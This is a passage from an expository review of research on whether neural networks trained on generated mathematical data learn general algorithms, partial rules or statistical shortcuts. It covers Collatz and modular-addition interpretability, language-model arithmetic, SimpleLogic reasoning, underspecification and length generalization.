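In most even bases, the wrong answers were close to, but not exactly, the correct answer multiplied by a power of two. Correct answers are always odd, so in an even base they end in an odd digit. A calculation with too few halvings gives an even number. In these cases, the base-26 model typically wrote an odd number that differed from the even one by 1, 13 or 169. It had learned both a valid calculation and the pattern that answers end in an odd digit, and the two conflicted on these inputs.

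In the best bases, the models fail at arithmetic before they get the loop lengths wrong, which doesn't fit Charton and Narayanan's conclusion that the loop lengths are hard and the arithmetic is easy. In base 32, 93% of the wrong answers were within 1% of the correct ones. A model that made nine upward steps instead of ten would be off by about a third, so these answers must reflect the right loop lengths. The errors were in the digits, about half of which were right on average, mostly at the beginning and end of the number.

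### Shortcuts, special cases and loops

Charton and Narayanan deny that the models depend on "shortcuts or shallow statistical properties" and say that the models learned real mathematics about Collatz sequences. This is convincing within the learned classes. The formula (3n + 1)/4 is not a shortcut, because it is correct for every number that ends in 001, whatever distribution the number comes from.

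The classes are also hard to see in an odd base. The last digit of a number in base 27 doesn't determine whether the number is even, let alone its last four binary digits. Charton and Narayanan trained networks to convert numbers between bases, and almost all of them failed, except for a few closely related bases such as 4 and 2. This is evidence against the idea that the odd-base models first convert their input to binary. How they recognise binary endings remains unexplained.

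They apparently do so only as part of the calculation. Networks trained to output only k and k′ were always right in bases that are powers of two, where the digits show the binary ending directly. In odd bases, they answered 1 and 1 for every input and scored 25%, although all but one of the odd-base networks trained to calculate the result scored higher. Charton and Narayanan suggest that networks get stuck on this answer because at least one of its two numbers is right for 75% of the inputs, and small changes to the network bring little improvement. So a network's failure to name a class is poor evidence that a similar network can't distinguish it.

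But having correct formulas for many classes is not the same as having a method for all of them. Someone who understands the loop can make a tenth upward step the same way as the ninth, without having seen an example with ten. The networks needed further training for each new pair, and they learned the pairs roughly in order of frequency. Charton and Narayanan write that the models "do not learn a general algorithm, valid for all inputs". In *Mathematical Discovery*, the slides of a later talk, Charton describes what the model learns as "a series of special cases".

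When a model learned a new pair, its accuracy on that class quickly became almost perfect. This suggests that it already had a general formula, rather than just a list of separate ones, and lacked only the right values of k and k′. The errors in odd bases are consistent with this, since the model applied a correct formula with the wrong k′. But a network that used the nearest entry in a list of formulas would make the same errors, so these results don't show which the model learned.

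Another experiment came close to separating the two possibilities. Charton and Narayanan made all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common in training, so that long upward runs were no longer rare. Accuracy fell to about 1% or less in odd bases. It also fell in most even bases, and dropped from 89.5% to 49.3% in base 50. In base 24, however, it rose from 99.7% to 100%, after rounding, so most of the remaining errors disappeared. This conflicts with Charton and Narayanan's conclusion that changing the distribution brings no improvement at best.

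The base-24 model might have learned to continue the upward steps for as long as necessary, or it might have learned 16 values of k instead of about ten. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because only one or two of 100,000 random odd numbers need more than 16 upward steps. Numbers below 10¹² can need up to 39, so one could test the model on inputs that need 17 or more, but Charton and Narayanan don't report doing this.

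In both tasks, the evidence suggests that the models learned partial rules. A model that retrieved near-copies of training examples would not be almost perfectly accurate across a whole class when the training data contain so few of its members. Retrieval also would not explain why wrong answers differ from correct ones by exact powers of two. A model that had learned a general procedure would not fail in base 10 on every pair whose greatest common divisor is 7, since many of these pairs are no harder for Euclid's algorithm than pairs with divisor 5. Regularities of the data generator are secondary, but they determine which classes the network learns first and what it answers when it has no rule.

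If a model has learned partial rules, its accuracy within each class should stay the same while its average accuracy changes with the mix of classes. Charton's two test sets for the greatest common divisor show this. The base-420 model scored 96.8% on random pairs but only about 38% when each divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common, although its answer for each divisor hadn't changed.

### A follow-up with single steps

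If loops are the main obstacle, a single Collatz step should be easier for networks to learn. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, tested this with numbers up to 200,000. The networks had to turn n into n/2 if it was even and 3n + 1 if it was odd. In all six bases, they reached practically 100% accuracy on held-out numbers when the training set was large enough. The base affected only how many different training numbers they needed. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 410 numbers in base 6, but about 6,200 in base 8 and 7,300 in base 2.

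The difference comes from carries. Computing 3n + 1 by hand means multiplying each digit by 3, adding the carry from the right, and passing a new carry to the left. In base 6, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17 with an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2. All three numbers lie between 12 and 18, so the outgoing carry is always 2. No other base-6 digit has an outgoing carry that depends on the incoming one either, so each digit of the answer depends only on two neighbouring digits of the input. In base 8, the digit 5 produces a carry of 1 if the sum is 15 and 2 if it is 16 or 17, so a change in the last digit of the input can affect the first digit of the answer.

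Gomezjurado Gonzalez used this to predict the easy bases before training. A second experiment replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, for which carries are simple in bases 10 and 20 but not in base 6. Models now needed about 470 training numbers in base 10 and about 10,000 in base 6. With too few training examples, the models in bases 8 and 16 made more errors on numbers with long chains of carries. They had learned a partial rule that worked for short chains, and more data extended it to longer ones.

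These results support the view that networks can learn the arithmetic of a single step, at least for numbers in the training range. They don't explain the poor scores on the long step in odd bases, because the follow-up used only six bases, all even. The last digit shows whether a number is odd in an even base, and halving involves only neighbouring digits, but in an odd base a network must combine all the digits just to choose between n/2 and 3n + 1.

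Gomezjurado Gonzalez also looked for the binary endings inside a network by training a simple classifier to read a property of the input from the network's internal numbers. For a base-8 model, the classifier recovered the remainder after division by 16, which is equivalent to the last four binary digits, with 100% accuracy. But it did equally well on an untrained network with random weights and on the input digits themselves. The trained network had an advantage only for properties that combine many digits. For example, the classifier could read the first digit of the answer in 99.5% of cases from the trained network, compared with 85.2% from the untrained one.

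## What study of the networks' internals has found

In the Collatz experiments, a network that used one general formula could have made the same errors as one that used a list of special formulas. Testing on more problems doesn't always show which method a network uses. If a task has only a few thousand possible inputs, a network that has stored every answer scores 100% on all of them, and so does a network that calculates each answer. The two differ only in how they get from input to output. Researchers can study this directly, because they can read every weight in a network and every intermediate number it computes, called an activation.

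Reading a network's activations can mislead on its own, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez's result with an untrained network showed, so researchers also change them. They delete some activations, or replace them with activations from a different problem (activation patching), and see how the answer changes. A correct account of the network's procedure should let them predict which changes will make the answer wrong.

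### Addition on a circle

The most complete account of this kind concerns modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible inputs and was tested on the rest.

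The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a number a, the angle is a × k × 360°/113, where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the angles α and β of the two numbers by the rules

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

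An angle that passes 360° starts again from zero, as the remainder does when a sum passes 113. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by adding up cos(α + β − γ) over the five frequencies, where γ is the answer's angle at each frequency. Every term is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for all others.

The same method works for remainders after division by 7. Take 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves 2. At frequency 1, the seven numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, or 102.9° after a full turn, which is the position of 2. The possible answers get these scores:

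| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The waves add up at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give the correct answer a score of 1 and two wrong answers 0.998 each, too close for a reliable choice. If the network's five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

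Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Stronger evidence came from altering the network and measuring its loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to correct answers. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When the researchers blocked the ten sine and cosine signals that the neurons send to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network therefore had no stored table of answers to use instead.

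This procedure is general in the sense used here because it works for every valid input, but the valid inputs form a short, fixed list. The network has no symbol for 500 and can't switch to another divisor.

### Grokking

The network developed this procedure during training. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), when it rose to nearly 100%. This is grokking in its original sense, unlike the late learning of small primes by Charton's networks.

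To see what happened during the wait, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the pairs without using the frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its accuracy hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and test accuracy jumped only after epoch 9,400.

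Weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, drove the switch from the memorised table to the angle procedure, which needs smaller weights. Networks without weight decay or a similar constraint did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. They correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses the test accuracy it had gained.

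*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as "a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding". The measurements support a transition, but a gradual one. For thousands of epochs, the network used both memorized answers and a growing general procedure, but its test score barely reflected the procedure. A network can therefore score low on held-out data even when its general procedure is nearly complete.

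### Equal accuracy from different procedures

Other networks reach 100% on modular addition by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention typically used the procedure described above, which the paper calls the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention to treat both numbers alike, the network still placed the numbers on circles but then averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

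In the example with 7, the average of the points for 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°. Doubling this angle gives 462.9°, so the answer is again 2. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure the Pizza because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle. Unlike the Clock, the Pizza gives a weak signal for points that are almost opposite each other, because their average lies near the centre. On a circle with radius 1, the average of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but the average of 5 and 1, which are almost opposite, is only 0.22 from it.

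This weakness distinguishes the two procedures. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, as the Pizza predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8% with only one of its circles but reached 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

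Most of the networks seem to have used neither procedure in its pure form. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy arranged the numbers in clear circles. With two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12%. The threshold for a clear circle was strict, and many of the networks had unusual attention settings, so these shares may not apply to ordinary transformers. Nanda and colleagues had found broadly similar results at other depths. Still, networks with perfect scores can use different procedures, so an account of one network can't be assumed to apply to another.

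The two procedures differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. The difference matters little to whether a network retrieves or calculates its answers, since both procedures calculate them.

### Many narrow rules in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for an arithmetic procedure in four language models that had learned arithmetic only from general text. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68 and patched in activations from other problems, such as 21 + 17, to find which parts of each model affected its answers. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, these parts accounted for 96% of the performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

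Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in this range more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but many together can. If one rule makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and further rules can narrow the choice. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

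Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Other rules still supported the correct answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. When the researchers instead switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to a given problem, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, the rules developed gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign of a different mechanism before them.

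These rules are narrower than the partial rules that Charton reconstructed, because one alone rarely solves a problem. Each applies to many problems, so they are not stored answers either. One main limit of the account is that the researchers defined the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as a match with an overlap of only 60%. Another is that the models read each number up to 1,000 as one symbol, so they never saw the separate digits that written arithmetic uses.

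### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a harder test, because a digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. In 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle column can contain up to four products, plus a carry that can depend on every column to its right.

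Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication problems. It got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers, and a network with 12 layers did no better. The networks learned the outer digits of the answers but never the middle ones. The same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy when the training examples at first included the written steps, which the researchers removed a few symbols at a time until only the problem and the answer remained.

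The successful network's first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the string. The second layer collects the products it needs for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues could also read the running total of each column, including the carry, much more accurately from this network than from the failed one. They then trained a new network without written steps but with the additional task of predicting the running total, and it reached 99% accuracy. This supports their diagnosis that ordinary training fails to discover the running total, but it also means the researchers supplied an important part of the method.

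A much smaller hint, a space between digits, can be enough for a transformer to learn to carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million problems, with many carries well represented. Accuracy was 1% without spaces between the digits and 89% in the best of three runs with them. The network works out the carry at the space before each digit and stores it as an angle on a ring. In one middle column, the researchers replaced the activations at this space with those from a problem that had the same column sum but a carry of 5 instead of 10. In up to 84% of cases, the network then wrote the digit that matches a carry of 5. The same replacement worked only partially in some other columns, and the researchers did not identify how the network computes the carry.

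They consider their result compatible with the bag of heuristics, because the language models had no such place for a carry. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, goes further and argues that the difficulty lies in the layout rather than in multiplication. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with only 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no errors on sampled numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers learned the single update perfectly on the same grid, but failed when they had to repeat it on larger ones. The small network runs a general procedure, but Wei provided the layout, the products and the correct result of every training step, so it had to learn only one local rule rather than discover long multiplication.

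### Integration and formula-writing models

Complete accounts of how a network computes its answers exist only for small, closed tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the work on modular addition to related operations. The accounts of multiplication are partial. There seems to be no comparable study of the integration model or of any other network that writes integrals. Shafiq and colleagues found that most work on machine learning in computer algebra did not address how to explain the models.

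The closest study of a network that writes formulas examines NeSymReS, the symbolic regression model that Voigt and colleagues tested on different input ranges. Like the integration model, it writes expressions in prefix notation. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) searched for the components the model needs to produce symbols such as + or sin. For sin, they found a set of 57. Sin remained among the model's three most probable symbols in every test when all other components were fixed at their average values, but in none when the 57 were fixed instead.

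Only 13 of Van Breda and Acar's 28 sets passed all the tests, and the sets contained between 40 and 78% of the components examined. Such results show where the model produces a symbol, but not how it selects a sine based on the data. Van Breda and Acar also trained classifiers to read the next symbol from individual components. The classifiers did nearly as well on components outside the sets as on those inside, another sign that the model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its components.

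Barket and colleagues studied integration itself, examining their transformer that predicts whether Maple's version of Risch's algorithm will succeed. The absolute value symbol pushed the prediction strongly toward failure, which makes sense because the algorithm is not proven to work with that function. But this network only chooses a method, and the analysis measured the influence of single symbols, not the network's intermediate steps.

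Activation patching could test for the partial rules that Welleck and colleagues' results suggest. The integration model integrates 30 cos(39x) correctly, as (10/13) sin(39x). If it computes the coefficient separately from the sine, patching some activations from this problem into another cosine problem should change the coefficient in that answer to 10/13 but leave the sine unchanged.

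## Why generated data can make a high score misleading: theory and a logic experiment

Until someone studies the integration model's internals in this way, claims about its methods must rest on its answers and training data. Some limits of generated data apply to any network. Researchers have proved one for hard yes-or-no problems and studied others in logic and graph tasks with a known correct procedure.

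### What an efficient generator leaves out

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved a theorem about programs that generate yes-or-no problems together with their answers. The theorem involves two classes of problems, NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, such as a finished colouring that shows three colours are enough for a map. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has one. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if one can quickly translate every problem in NP into it. Deciding whether three colours are enough for a map is an example.

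According to the theorem, if NP and coNP differ, any efficient generator of labelled examples for an NP-hard problem draws them from an easier sub-problem. The proof takes four steps:

1. A generator turns a string of random bits into a problem and its correct answer. If it is efficient, the number of bits and steps grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.
2. Suppose that it produces a problem with the answer "no". The random bits are then a certificate, because anyone can run the generator on them again and get the same problem with the same answer. This works for "yes" too.
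3. Among the problems that the generator can produce, both answers therefore have short certificates.
4. If the generator could produce every problem, the whole NP-hard problem would be in coNP. Every problem in NP translates into it, so all of NP would be in coNP and the two classes would be equal, which contradicts the assumption.

The generator must miss infinitely many problems, because if it missed only finitely many, one could add them by hand and it would miss none. A network can therefore score perfectly on held-out problems from this generator without being trained or tested on any of the missing ones.

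The theorem doesn't establish how large the missing share is, and the easier problem can still be hard. For example, a program can multiply random primes to generate questions about whether the product has a factor below some limit. The list of prime factors certifies either answer, so this problem is in both classes, yet factoring large numbers still takes an enormous amount of computation.

Yehuda and colleagues ran their experiment on conjunctive query containment, an NP-hard problem about databases. The task is to decide whether every result of a first query is also a result of a second, whatever the database contains. If the first asks for cities with a flight to a city that has a flight to Paris, and the second for cities with any outgoing flight, the answer is "yes". A generator can guarantee a "no" by, for example, making the second query also require a train connection when the first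 doesn't mention trains. But a network can learn to detect that mismatch without otherwise comparing the queries.

Yehuda and colleagues conclude from the experiment that common ways of generating data lead researchers to overestimate accuracy. They acknowledge that an easier sub-problem may be all a user needs, and that the theorem doesn't apply to methods that learn without labelled examples.

### Why the theorem does not cover integration

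The paper comments on Lample and Charton's generator and on Davis's critique of it, but the theorem doesn't apply to their integration model, because that model has to write an expression rather than answer yes or no, and all its training problems have solutions. If the size limit is high enough, backward generation can reach any elementary integral that its symbols can express, so in principle it excludes no class of solvable problems.

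For integration, the gaps depend on how likely each problem is and what form it appears in. Backward generation could in principle produce x³ sin x, but this is extremely unlikely. It could also produce Davis's complicated way of writing 1, but the simplifier removes it. A better generator can shrink such gaps, but no efficient generator could close the gap in the theorem.

One restriction does resemble the theorem. The integral of x¹⁰⁰⁰ sin x has 1,001 terms, so a generator that must write out every answer can't produce many problems of this kind. A network that writes out its answers couldn't solve them efficiently either, so this limit hardly affects the dispute.

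The theorem is closer to a different task, deciding whether a function has an elementary integral. The generator can produce "yes" examples by starting from the integral. To produce a "no" example, it needs a proof that no elementary integral exists, for example from Risch's algorithm, so its "no" examples would all be functions that its method of proof can handle.

### A logic task that a network could solve perfectly

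*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a small logical language called SimpleLogic to show that unlikely problems can matter as much as impossible ones. Each problem lists some facts, such as "Alice is kind", and some rules, such as "If kind and calm, then happy". The task is to decide whether a further statement, such as "Alice is happy", follows. A problem has 5 to 30 properties and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowing English doesn't help.

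A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. For example, given the facts A and B and the rules "if A, then C" and "if B and C, then D", the first round proves C and the second proves D. The problems need zero to six steps.

Zhang and colleagues used BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on ordinary text. Before training it on logic, they proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. They did this by choosing the weights by hand. The first layer puts the facts and rules into a standard format, and each later layer carries out one round. In each round, attention copies the current truth value of each property to the conditions that mention it. The copied value is at least 0.8 for a true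 condition and at most 0.2 for a false one. The layer adds the three values of a rule to get s, and then computes

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)].

If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion becomes true. If any condition is false, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. Rules with fewer than three conditions are filled out with conditions that are always true. The 12-layer version solved all the problems it was built for, which take up to ten steps.

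A trained network of the same size therefore has room for the correct procedure. The proof leaves open whether training will find it.

### Two ways to sample the same problems

If problems were chosen uniformly from SimpleLogic, over 99.99% would have 30 properties and 120 rules, so Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. In the rules-first method, the program draws the numbers of properties, facts and rules, fills in random facts and rules, and works out the answer. In the labels-first method, it decides at random which properties are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those choices. Both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, so the two distributions differ only in how likely each problem is.

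For each method, the researchers generated 80,000 problems for every number of steps and set some aside for testing. They also trained a network on both kinds of data and tested it on a variant of the labels-first method that tends to allow more alternative proofs. These are the accuracies in percent by number of steps:

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
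| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, more proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

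The labels-first network looks better than the rules-first one on its own test, with 99.0% against 95.5% on six-step problems. It does much worse on the other generator's problems, getting a third of the one-step problems wrong. These are no longer than the one-step problems it was trained on and no harder to solve by forward chaining, so it can't have learned that procedure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of these networks has learned to reason. This seems too strong for the rules-first network, which solves 99.3% of the two-step problems from the unfamiliar generator. It may well have learned a partial rule for short proofs and rely on something else for longer ones. Zhang and colleagues reply that accuracy on short proofs never reaches 100%, even on familiar data. But the labels-first network's accuracy there does round to 100%, and one error in 500 is weak evidence against a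 rule. The drop to 92.5% on two-step problems in the last row is a better reason to doubt that networks handle short proofs reliably.

### Statistical features

A network could rely on the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "yes". In the rules-first data, "yes" is correct for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call such a quantity a statistical feature. Other examples are the number of facts and the average number of properties per statement, which matters because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply. The number of rules also predicts the answer in the labels-first data and under uniform sampling, though with varying strength, so these features don't come from a careless generator.

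To test whether the network uses the number of rules, the researchers discarded problems until "yes" and "no" were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. On six-step problems from this balanced set, the rules-first network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on balanced data scored 68.1% on the labels-first problems, compared with 57.3% without balancing.

Zhang and colleagues write that only reliance on the number of rules can explain the drop to 88.3%. But the balanced problems seem to be harder, which may explain part of the drop. Even the network trained on them scored lower on them (94.4%) than on the original kind (97.0%). The improvement on labels-first problems is stronger evidence that relying on the number of rules had hindered more general learning.

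Balancing is expensive. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "yes", one can keep all the "no" problems and only as many "yes" problems, which leaves a share of 2(1 − p). To end up with as many problems as before, the generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. The cost rises quickly when features combine:

| Problems with | Share with the answer "yes" | Problems needed, as a multiple |
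|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | 5.5 |
| also 2.65 to 2.75 properties per statement | 0.975 | 20.0 |
| also 58 rules | 0.991 | 55.6 |

Zhang and colleagues infer that nobody can remove all statistical features, since there are countless combinations and many are too complex to identify. Their argument is convincing when features are removed by discarding problems, as they did, but a generator could instead avoid a feature from the start. Training also only needs data on which the correct procedure is easier to find than the alternatives, or works better than they do, even if some statistical features remain.

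Statistical features are also more likely to make a score misleading on a yes-or-no task than on integration. If a feature makes "yes" 92.7% likely, a model can score highly without calculating anything. In integration, knowing that the answer is probably short or contains a logarithm still leaves a vast number of possible expressions.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the wider problem of underspecification, in which a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Suppose every training example has two equal inputs, a = b, and the answer is their sum. Then a + b, 2a and 2b all fit perfectly, and all three are also correct on any held-out example where a = b. But for a = 1 and b = 5, they give 6, 2 and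 10.

With underspecification, a model that works as intended could score as well as one that doesn't, but nothing in the procedure selects it. A conflict between the training data and the intended use is a different problem. In one medical example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, and a network relied on the marks. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best possible score on that data required using them.

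Training a model several times, changing only the random starting weights, can distinguish these two problems. If the data force the model to use the wrong feature, all runs should fail in the same way. If the training procedure is underspecified, the runs should have similar held-out scores but behave differently on other tests. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

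Addition provides a mathematical example. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained transformers on sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. They wrote the units first and labelled matching digits with the same letter, in the style of a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8 for 42 + 39 = 81. Ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect on sums of the lengths seen in training. On 100-digit sums, the best run got more than 98% right, while others did far worse. Changing only the order of the training examples also produced large differences in accuracy.

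A perfect held-out score therefore doesn't determine how a network behaves elsewhere, even when its design and training set are fixed. The SimpleLogic results are only partly an example of this, because the trained network scored 95.5% on six-step rules-first problems, where forward chaining would have scored 100%. The correct procedure would have fit the data better, but the network didn't learn it.

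### Data that lead to the correct procedure

Varied training data can rule out some of the alternatives, as Charton's eigenvalue experiments showed. Work on graphs shows more exactly which data help. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to decide for every pair of points whether a path connects them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but got nearly none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups of ten with every point joined to all the others in its group.

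The networks were large enough. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which a layer can combine three previously identified connections into one. If the network has identified which points lie within d steps of each other, the next layer extends this to 3d. The first layer reaches three steps and the second nine, so L layers reach 3ᴸ. The ends of a ten-point chain are nine steps apart, so two layers are enough. Ye and colleagues also proved that, if no weight is negative, such a network must fail on some graph with a path of 3ᴸ + 1 steps.

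Some of the random graphs had longer paths. A two-layer network can't follow connections far enough to establish that two points ten steps apart are connected. Training can still raise its score by making it answer "connected" whenever both points have many lines, which is often right in random graphs. Ye and colleagues proved that, in their simplified network, training on graphs with short enough paths strengthens the correct algorithm, while training on enough graphs with longer paths strengthens this shortcut. When they removed the graphs with longer paths from the training data, both simplified and standard transformers learned the correct algorithm.

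In this case, less varied data gave a more general result. Adding harder problems can push a network towards guessing if it can't solve them. The proof depends on the simplified design, but the experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in standard transformers.

Saparov and colleagues (2024) reply more directly to Zhang and colleagues in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their network had to choose the next point on a path from a start to a goal in a directed graph, which is equivalent to finding a proof when every rule has a single condition. Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on problems that required more. They then built a generator that made every search distance equally common and removed useful shortcuts. After training on 883 million examples, a six-layer network was nearly perfect on test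 problems from all three of their generators.

By tracing which activations affected the answers, they found that for each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, much as in the algorithm that Ye and colleagues analysed. So statistical features don't necessarily prevent a network from learning search from examples, although the rules here are simpler than in SimpleLogic. However, a network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing larger, and learning became harder as the graphs grew, even for bigger networks.

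### From short problems to long ones

Theorists have tried to predict when a transformer that has learned a task on short inputs will also handle longer ones. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an idealised learner that sees every input up to some length and chooses roughly the simplest transformer that fits them all. They proved that this learner eventually succeeds on every task programmable in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count earlier symbols and compare the counts. One such task is deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. The theorem does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding numbers of any length.

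In experiments, transformers trained on lengths up to 50 generally succeeded on lengths up to 150 when the researchers had found a C-RASP program for the task, and failed otherwise. The failure on addition is consistent with the 100-digit sums of Zhou and colleagues, who labelled the digits and encoded positions differently. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and Brandfonbrener, 2025) gives a related condition, that each output symbol should depend on only a small, fixed number of earlier symbols. Adding two numbers with the units first meets this condition, because each digit of the sum depends on two digits and a carry. Adding a list of any length in one step violates it, which may be why Saxton and colleagues' networks failed when a sum had more terms than in training.

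Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that training a network on longer examples of one task can help it handle longer inputs of a related task, but the results varied with the starting weights.

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first bounds on how long training inputs must be for transformers with one or two layers to generalize to longer inputs. They showed that, given two networks and any long input, one can construct a shorter input on which each network behaves almost as it does on the long one. So if the two networks agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on long ones. The required training length grows with the size of the weights and the number of different symbols.

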